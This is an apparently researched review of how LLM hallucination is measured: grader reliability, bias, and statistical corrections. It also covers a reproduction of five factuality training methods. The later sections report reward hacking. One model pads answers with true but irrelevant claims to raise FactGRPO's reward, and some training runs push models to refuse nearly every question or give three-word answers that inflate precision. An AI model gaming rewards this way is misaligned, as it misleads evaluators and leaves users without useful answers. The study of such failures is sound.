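| Effective rank | How many dimensions the internal states span | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | How widely the internal states spread within one answer | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Switching from ROUGE labels to the grader's labels lowered the scores of 28 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset, and raised the other eight. It also changed which detector came first, from effective rank on Llama's answers and Eigenscore on Mistral's to semantic entropy on both.

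The paper's headline figure is a drop in AUROC of up to 45.9%. This maximum is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one dataset, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The difference of 0.268 is 45.9% of the new score, but most readers would understand a drop as a share of the original score, which is 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, since perplexity's lead over the chance level of 0.5 shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, or by about three quarters.

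### Why longer answers made detectors look good

Long answers score low on ROUGE-L whether or not they are right, because the answer's length is in the denominator of the score. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens (pieces of words) consistently fell below the threshold. A detector whose scores rise with answer length will therefore match the ROUGE labels well, even if its scores don't depend on whether the answer is right. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC on one dataset had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

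They then used length as a detector, this time with five example answers in the prompts and with the grader's labels. The best length measure on Llama's answers was how much the length varied between repeated answers, with an average AUROC of 0.751. On Mistral's, it was the average length, with 0.713. Each beat several more elaborate detectors, but semantic entropy did better than both (0.773 on Llama and 0.732 on Mistral). Someone choosing a length measure in advance could also choose badly, since variation in length, the best measure on Llama, scored only 0.610 on Mistral.

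The example answers made ROUGE more reliable, probably because they led the models to answer in the same short form as the reference. Effective rank's loss on Llama shrank from 0.127 without examples to 0.029 with them. ROUGE also agreed better with the grader's labels than four other automatic measures did, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. Much of the harm may therefore come from the fixed threshold of 0.3, which is not adjusted for how wordy a model is.

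### Was the new grader right?

The lower scores are only as trustworthy as GPT-4o mini's labels. To check those labels, three volunteers judged 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Kappa with the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

These figures fit a single set of counts. The volunteers found 70 hallucinations, and both methods flagged 67 of them. GPT-4o mini also flagged 24 correct answers, and ROUGE flagged 100. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with high precision and says that it misses many hallucinations, which is the reverse of what these numbers show.)

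The researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed. When two methods disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination, one must be wrong, so error rates are probably higher in this sample than on ordinary answers. ROUGE's precision of 0.40 therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of its general performance. The sample does show that GPT-4o mini is more reliable when the two disagree, since it made 27 errors and ROUGE made 103.

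GPT-4o mini's errors could still distort the new scores. For example, if its 24 false alarms were mostly long answers, length would again seem to be a better detector than it is.

### The case for graders

A kappa of 0.72 with people is a good result for a small model on a sample full of difficult cases, given that people reach 0.80 with each other. Larger models have done at least as well on similar tasks. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare a medical model's answers about hospital patients with reference answers, and asked three medical students to do the same for 100 of them. GPT-4o matched the students' majority verdict on 94 answers, while the individual students matched it on 89, 87 and 80. Each student's vote counted towards the majority, so the comparison favoured the students.

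The majority of the three students accepted 87 of the 100 answers, so a grader that accepted everything would have matched it on 87%. GPT-4o's kappa with the majority is still about 0.75. However, the majority is a weak reference, because the students' kappa with each other was only 0.29. One of them, a first-year student, was stricter than the other two.

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked about 30 models for his biography and marked every error by hand. He could be surer of the truth because the subject was his own life. He then gave five graders the biographies and a list of all the false statements he had found in any of them, and asked which of those statements each biography contained.

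| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Judging by the recall figures, the two weakest graders seem to have been tested on 100 known errors and the other three on 88. The sets were therefore probably not identical, but this cannot explain such a wide range of results. GPT-4o mini, which did well in *The Illusion of Progress*, is the worst grader here, so a grader validated on one task needs to be validated again on the next. Gemini 3 Pro, the best grader, made four errors when it wrote Monperrus's biography, while GPT-4o mini made none, so writing accurately and grading accurately are evidently different skills.

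An F1 of 0.93 shows that a strong model can recognise errors a person has already identified but, as Monperrus acknowledges, not that it would find new ones.

### Longer answers and different instructions

Agreement is lower when a grader has to check a long answer against a rubric or a document. Cheng and colleagues compared the grader for their leaderboard's image benchmark with human annotators. Macro-F1 was 72 for judging whether an answer covered the essential facts and 78 for judging whether it contained a contradiction. The grader rejected 36% of the answers that people considered complete and passed 17% of those that people considered incomplete.

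The grader's instructions matter as well. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven sets of instructions with each of three graders, on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. GPT-4o's macro-F1 ranged from 47 to 70 depending on the instructions. With the worst instructions, it passed 98% of the ungrounded responses (those the document didn't support). Its plain agreement with people was still higher with those instructions (84%) than with the best ones (81%), because most of the responses were grounded and it passed nearly all of them.

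The range was even wider in Zhang's experiment with half answers, where GPT-4.1's overall accuracy varied from 57% to 93% depending on the instructions. A description of a grader is therefore incomplete if it names only the model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five graders that decide whether a document supports a claim. Two were OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MiniCheck-FlanT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, were smaller models trained for the task. The claims came from 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, answers to questions and similar texts. Godbole and Jia treated the four parts of one dataset as separate datasets, for a total of 14.

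The leaderboard for these datasets ranks graders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. The two best, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, scored 77.4% and 76.2%, but they often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims both graders rejected by the number at least one rejected. It was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. If two graders each reject 20 claims and have 13 in common, the overlap is 13/27, or 48%. A developer who studies rejected claims to find out what a model gets wrong could draw different conclusions depending on the grader.

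Two graders with the same balanced accuracy can produce very different error rates. On a dataset of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same two rates swapped. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a grader with GPT-4 Turbo's rates would reject 341 claims, and one with those rates swapped would reject 491. The measured error rates would be 34% and 49%, although the true rate is 10%.

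On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2. When a whole summary was counted as unsupported if any of its claims was, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

Graders are often good enough to rank models even if their estimates of the models' error rates are off. Godbole and Jia tested this on the eight datasets that had responses from at least six models. They counted a pair of models as misjudged if the grader found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or the other way round. On average, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. No grader found one model significantly better when the human labels showed the other to be significantly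 better. However, the test had limited power to find such reversals, because each dataset had at most six models and many of them were similar in ability.

The graders also relied on word overlap, which had made ROUGE misleading. They tended to accept unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. A model that paraphrases accurately may therefore score lower than one that copies sentences but gets a detail wrong.

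Graders that cannot read a long document at once split it into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it, so they can wrongly reject a claim that combines facts from two chunks. When Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read long documents in chunks, it accepted claims about 6% less often.

### Changing the graders of FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues had three models grade every response and averaged the results. All three were also among the models tested. The table gives the share of responses that each grader passed, averaged over the test's public and private halves, before the step that disqualifies evasive responses.

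| Responses from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader | GPT-4o as grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

Scores differ by about 15 points between graders but by at most seven between models. The validation results explain much of the difference between graders. With the instructions chosen for the leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and GPT-4o 32%. GPT-4o was also the most likely to reject grounded responses. However, the graders largely agreed on which of the nine models were strong or weak, and all three put OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview at the bottom.

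For the second version of the test, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the three graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the instructions. They validated the new graders on 320 labelled responses. The published figures imply that 68 of these were ungrounded, and that the graders performed as follows:

| Grader | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) | Macro-F1 |
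|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 65.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were the best graders that Cheng and colleagues tried, but more than half of each one's rejections were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 responses, close to the 68 that were actually ungrounded, but only because the ungrounded responses it missed nearly offset the grounded ones it wrongly rejected. GPT-5 rejected 115.

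Because of the change, scores from the two versions of the leaderboard are not comparable. The best model on the original, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro led the second with 74.2%. The lower score is more likely due to stricter graders than to Google's models becoming less faithful to documents.

There was good reason to replace the old graders. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the ungrounded responses in the first validation and 85% (58 of 68) in the second, when given the original instructions. The two samples may differ in several ways, but the increase fits a pattern described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers. In one study the survey cites, the share of wrong answers a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the tested model became stronger. As models improve,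 their remaining errors may become harder to spot, which would make an old grader overstate the improvement.

### Do graders favour related models?

Jacovi and colleagues report that the three models they used as graders scored their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Part of this gap could reflect real differences in quality, since a model that writes better responses should get higher scores from every grader, including itself.

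It is more useful to check whether graders agree on the gap between two models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o both rated Gemini's responses about 1.5 points above Claude's, while Claude rated its own 1.4 points above Gemini's. This looks like favouritism, though differences this small could also be due to chance. GPT-4o, however, rated Gemini's responses above its own.

A grader can underrate a model from its own family. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two graders mark answers that Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but Gemma 4, a newer model from the same family, put it 11.5 points behind. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, made almost the same error, so the error did not come from favouring a related model.

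A grader's favouritism towards related models is a smaller problem than differences in strictness between graders, but it is harder to remove. If one grader marks every model, its strictness affects them all, while its favouritism can change their order. On the second version of FACTS Grounding, a bonus of three points from one of the two graders would raise a model's average by about one and a half points. This could not account for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5, but it could change the order of models with close scores. The search test in the same leaderboard has only one grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, though comparing short answers with a key gives it less opportunity to favour related models.

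Using several graders dilutes each one's preferences, but it helps less with errors they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading graders together are worth only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Even a grader that isn't biased towards any model can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 10% of a model's claims are false, the grader correctly flags 9% of all claims (0.90 × 10%) and wrongly flags 4.5% (0.05 × 90%), so the measured error rate is 13.5%. Now suppose a second model also makes 10% false claims, but its wording leads the grader to wrongly flag 10% of its true claims. Its measured error rate is 9% + 9% = 18%, so it appears to make a third more errors than the first model.

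In general, if e is the true error rate, s the share of errors that the grader catches and f its false-alarm rate, the measured rate m is

m = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

e = (m − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for language-model graders. For the two models above, it gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10% and (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 10%. In practice nobody knows s and f, so people have to label a sample of answers to estimate them.

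The formula also shows that an imperfect grader overstates the error rate when errors are rare and understates it when they are common, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) illustrates. With s at 90% and f at 5%, the change from overstating to understating happens at a true error rate of one third. False alarms also make a model's improvement look smaller. If its true error rate falls by four fifths, from 10% to 2%, the measured rate falls only by half, from 13.5% to 6.7%.

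The formula brings the FACTS Grounding scores from different graders closer together. The next table applies it to the pass rates above, using the error rates from the first validation.

| Responses from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader | GPT-4o as grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 81% | 91% |

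The correction reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same responses from 14 or 15 points to 5, 6 and 10 points. The largest remaining gap comes from Claude's score for its own responses, which fits with favouritism. However, the false-pass rates were estimated from only about 60 ungrounded responses, so errors in those rates could also explain that gap.

### The correction in Med-HEAL

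Liao and colleagues used the formula to report results for a method of reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question about a hospital patient, then looks for an error in its answer. If it finds one, it rewrites the answer using a similar corrected example, and keeps the new version only if it seems better. They tested the method on five models with 962 questions, using GPT-4o as the grader.

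Their version of the formula corrects the share of right answers instead of the error rate. They estimated from the 100 answers the students had checked that GPT-4o accepts 95.4% of correct answers (83 of 87) and 15.4% of wrong ones (2 of 13). The two table columns headed "by the formula" show GPT-4o's raw scores corrected with these rates.

| Model | Without the method, raw | Without it, by the formula | With the method, raw | With it, by the formula | With it, as reported |
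|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 53.8% | 48.0% | 50.8% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 76.9% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.4% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

The reported scores without the method match the formula to within a tenth of a point, but those with the method do not. The paper describes the scores with the method as the best results, so they may come from different runs. The difference matters most for BioMistral, whose raw score fell by three points with the method, while the paper reports a corrected gain of 2.3 points. For DeepSeek, the paper reports a gain of nine points, but the raw scores support a gain of about six.

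The correction is also based on little evidence. A rate of 2 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 45%, and across that range BioMistral's corrected score without the method would fall from about 55% to 17%. All 13 wrong answers came from BioMistral, and Liao and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o makes the same mistakes on the other four models.

The scores conflict even for BioMistral. By majority vote, the students accepted 87% of a random sample of its answers, but its corrected score on the full set is 48%. Either the sample was unusual or the grader was run under different conditions for the two sets of scores. In both cases, the estimated error rates may not apply.

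### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative error rate whenever the measured rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items in different peer reviews are similar. GPT-5.4 had a false-alarm rate of 3.2% in that study, so it could not have distinguished a true rate of zero from a slightly higher one.

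Correcting a grader's defect rate doesn't help when the grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, the grader found no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected defect rate was zero or below.

The correction formula can also give scores above 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a coverage score of 67.7% on the FACTS image benchmark, but the grader passed only 64% of complete answers in the validation, so a model whose answers were all complete should have scored about 64%. If the published score is the share of answers that passed, the corrected score is about 107%, and the grader must have behaved differently on the leaderboard than in the validation.

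The formula divides by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. The weaker the grader, the more the formula magnifies any mistake in the inputs. In the example of the two equally accurate models, using the first model's false-alarm rate for both would give corrected error rates of 10% and 15.3%, widening the false gap from 4.5 points to 5.3.

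The problem was severe in Fiedler's biology test. For Qwen 2.5's answers, s − f was 0.38 with Mistral Large as grader and 0.53 with Gemma 4. For Gemma 3's answers, it was only 0.09 and 0.18, barely better than guessing. The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, which was actually 4.8 percentage points.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
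| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made a wrong result much worse, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded the true value. With separate rates, the intervals were about 100 points wide, so the estimates were useless. PPI++, a newer method, starts from the accuracy people found in a labelled sample of the model's answers. It then adjusts this figure by part of the difference between the grader's scores on the whole test and on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is weaker. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. In mathematics, where the graders were better and the two models were practically tied, PPI++ came within about a point of the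 true value, while the correction with shared rates put Gemma 3 six to nine points behind.

Godbole and Jia found similar problems with the same formula, which they call "adjusted counts". They estimated a grader's error rates on one model's responses and used them to correct the scores of five other models. They also tried a simpler remedy, moving the threshold at which the grader accepts a claim until its estimate of the error rate on the labelled responses was correct. The table shows how far the results were from the human-labelled error rates on average, in percentage points.

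| Type of text | No correction | Rogan-Gladen | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four types of text. It did worst when the labelled responses came from the most accurate model, because those responses contained too few errors to estimate how many the grader catches. In that case, the estimates' average error on the first set of news summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. The adjusted threshold helped every time, but it requires a grader that gives a numerical score.

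Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's error rates separately for each model, publishing them with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are high or differ between models. People then have to label answers from every new model, which removes much of the saving that makes graders attractive. If a model makes few errors, people may have to label many answers to find enough of them. At an error rate of 2%, finding 50 errors takes about 2,500 answers.

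## An independent reproduction of five methods said to improve factuality

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five methods for training a model to state facts more accurately. They rebuilt each method as its paper describes, then applied all five to the same model and compared the results.

### What the five methods train on

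Most of the methods have two main stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it learns to favour some answers over others, either from a stored collection of good and bad answers or from rewards for new answers it writes during training.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on more factual text can make its own answers less factual. When Llama 2 7B could consult retrieved documents, the FActScore of its biographies (the share of supported claims) rose from 39.1 to 55.4. But after fine-tuning on these better biographies, the model scored only 35.7 without the documents, against 37.9 after fine-tuning on biographies it had written unaided. The researchers' explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to state things it doesn't know. FLAME therefore fine-tunes a model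 on its own answers to factual instructions and on human answers to the rest. A second stage trains the model on pairs of its own answers, favouring the one with the larger share of supported claims, and on other pairs that reward following instructions. With Llama 2 70B, the biography score was 47.9, compared with 42.3 after standard training. A GPT-4 Turbo grader preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain did not seem to make them less helpful.

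*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels both whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence is good if the evidence supports every claim in it. Its training raised the F1@100 of Google's small Gemma 2B model from 61.7 to 86.5. The number of claims per answer doubled, from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Based on these averages, doubling the claims without improving precision would have raised F1@100 to about 87, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

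In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train models that write out their reasoning before answering short questions. A right answer earns the full reward, and a wrong one earns partial credit if Wikipedia supports the facts in the reasoning. After training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model correctly answered 4.56% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, up from 1.92%.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The method bases the reward for a long answer on VeriScore, the automatic claim checker, and adds a small bonus if another model prefers the answer to a reference answer. Over six sets of prompts, the average precision of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of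 the time.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question. It counts the model as knowing the answer if at least one of the six is right, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. It adds both results to the prompt in words, trains the model with rewards, and has a second model correct the answers using Wikipedia passages. The paper defines precision as the share of right answers among questions the model is counted as knowing. For Llama 3 8B, precision averaged 74.3% on three question sets, compared with 61.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from FAITH's own supervised stage, which reached 72.3%. Reward training raised precision to 73.8%, and the Wikipedia corrections raised it to 74.3%.

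### Rebuilding each method in its own setup

Amatya and colleagues used the original code, data and trained models where these were available. None of the five papers' results held up in full.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography score, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME: answers preferred to those of standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
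| FactAlign: gain in F1@100, released Llama 3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign: gain in F1@100, retrained Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: SimpleQA accuracy without refusals, released model | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: precision on factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH: gain in precision from the reward training | +1.2 | +0.3 |

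Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the methods than others. In the reproduction, FLAME's gain on biographies was about half as large as originally reported, and its answers were clearly less helpful than the standard model's. But Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 used to judge helpfulness. The reproduction had to use substitutes, which may partly explain the weaker results.

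The FactAlign model that Amatya and colleagues retrained did worse than its baseline, but they had left out the general conversation data that the original training included. Huang and Chen had also tried leaving it out and found no gain (61.3, against 61.7 before training). The model that Huang and Chen released did improve on its base model. It made about as many claims per answer (45, against 46), but 19% fewer unsupported ones and 6% more supported ones. This is the study's best evidence that one of the methods can make a model somewhat more accurate.

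The FactGRPO run was too short to show much about the published method. It lasted 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and it trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had barely begun to learn how to earn a higher reward. The FAITH run made two passes over about a tenth of the available training prompts and omitted the Wikipedia corrections.

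### How KnowRL's score rose

Amatya and colleagues did reproduce KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA, but the KnowRL model answered fewer questions correctly than the original model. They tested the original and the KnowRL model released by Ren and colleagues on 500 questions.

| | Original model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |
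| Accuracy on all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled because the questions the model refused were dropped from the denominator. The new figure is also based on two right answers, and with one fewer it would have been 2.9%. The trained model is arguably better, since it made 407 fewer false statements and gave seven fewer right answers. But describing a rise from 1.92% to 4.56% as a gain in "accuracy" implies that the model knows more or is better at recalling what it knows, and these counts are not evidence of either.

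In a later version of the paper, Ren and colleagues report refusals separately and average over five answers to each question. With training, the DeepSeek model's refusals rose from 34% to 49%, its wrong answers fell from 62% to 48%, and its correct answers fell from 3.2% to 2.8%.

The later version's reward encourages refusal. A right answer scores 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is less than the score for refusing whenever p is below two thirds. The partial credit for factual reasoning lowers this threshold somewhat, but a model that gets 2% of SimpleQA right is still far below it.

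Small changes in training can make a model refuse almost every question. In four runs that skipped the initial fine-tuning or used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, the model declined about 97% or more of the training questions by the end. In a run that followed the paper, it declined 0.2%.

### One model, four tests

To compare the five methods on the same model, Amatya and colleagues applied each one to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. VeriScore checked 495 biographies and the answers to 253 instructions that call for facts. The base model in the table received Meta's usual training, without any of the five methods.

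| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | Instructions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% |
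| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% |

No method significantly improved any score in this table. FactGRPO answered 18 more SimpleQA questions correctly than the base model, but it attempted about three times as many questions, and the number of wrong answers rose from about 154 to 534.

Two significant gains appeared, both on biographies, when a language model first removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.342, against 0.325 for the base model, but this tiny gain was no longer significant at K = 23. FAITH's precision also improved, because its answers were only about three words long.

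Amatya and colleagues also scored the models after supervised fine-tuning alone, before the second stage. The second stage changed each method's short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and long-answer precision and F1@K by less than three points. FactGRPO's and FAITH's large losses on TruthfulQA were already present after fine-tuning. The comparison therefore mostly tests the fine-tuning data, although most of these methods are distinguished by their rewards.

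A check with the methods' own rewards supports this. A trained model should score higher than the base model on the reward it was trained for. After adjusting for length, FLAME's answers scored lower than the base model's on FLAME's reward, and KnowRL's scored about the same as the base model's on KnowRL's reward. FactGRPO's answers did score higher on its own reward, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over factuality. Alternatively, the shortened training may have been too weak to change the models much.

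### One-word answers

After training with FAITH, the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to three, and VeriScore extracted fewer than one claim per answer. Unlike precision, F1@K penalises such short answers, and FAITH's F1@K on the filtered biographies was only 0.036.

Precision also depends on how the evaluator scores answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues count them as zero, which gives FAITH a precision of 10.1% on the instructions. Leaving them out would raise it to 78.1%, the highest of any model on those instructions, but that figure would be based on a handful of very short answers.

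The brevity comes from the fine-tuning data, which consist of questions with answers of a few words. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because the FAITH paper presents the method as a general way to improve factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving a short answer to a factual question, and all four of their test sets contain questions of that kind. The long-form results show that FAITH should not be used for biographies, but they are not evidence against what Dong and colleagues measured. FAITH's 25-point loss on TruthfulQA is stronger evidence against the method, though many of those questions also call for a full sentence.

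The model trained with FAITH also never declined a SimpleQA question, although one of the method's aims is to make models refuse what they don't know. In the published formula, a right answer earns one point, and the knowledge state adds or subtracts up to two more. That second amount depends only on the question, not on the model's response, so a refusal can never earn more than a wrong guess. In the reproduction on FAITH's own test sets, the model refused almost nothing, even though it had classed between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown.

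### True claims that don't answer the question

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. Nearly all of these claims were true, and the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

FactGRPO's reward for an answer with S supported claims out of T is

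reward = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × B

where B is 1 if the comparison model prefers the answer to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, which removes the explicit reward for detail and leaves the first term in charge. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes extra claims worthwhile. One supported claim on its own earns 1/2, and ten earn 10/11, though precision is 100% in both cases.

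Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported changes the first term, on average, from S / (1 + T) to (S + p) / (2 + T). This is an increase whenever

p > S / (1 + T)

So adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value. That value is always below 1, so adding a statement that is almost certain to find support, such as "garden designers plan gardens", raises it. An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 5/11, or 0.45, on this term. Adding ten obviously true claims would raise the score to 15/21, or 0.71. Even if the padding made the comparison model reject the answer, the loss would be only 0.1.

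Chen and colleagues knew of this problem. In an early experiment, their model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with a string of correct facts about immigration law. They added the comparison term to discourage such answers, and tested several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | GPT-4o prefers the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
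| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison (μ = 0.1), the main version | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Of the three versions, the one with the highest precision and the most supported claims under VeriScore did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained general statements with little bearing on the question.

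The evidence that the main version still pads its answers is weaker. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, but the share was at least as high in the other models that write at length, reaching 46%. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered precision on biographies less for FactGRPO (4 points) than for the base model (7 points). The answer about Diego Suarez came from a first run that mistakenly left out the comparison term. The formula clearly rewards padding, and Chen and colleagues' own tests show that models learn to exploit it, but the short reproduction doesn't show that its training made padding more common.

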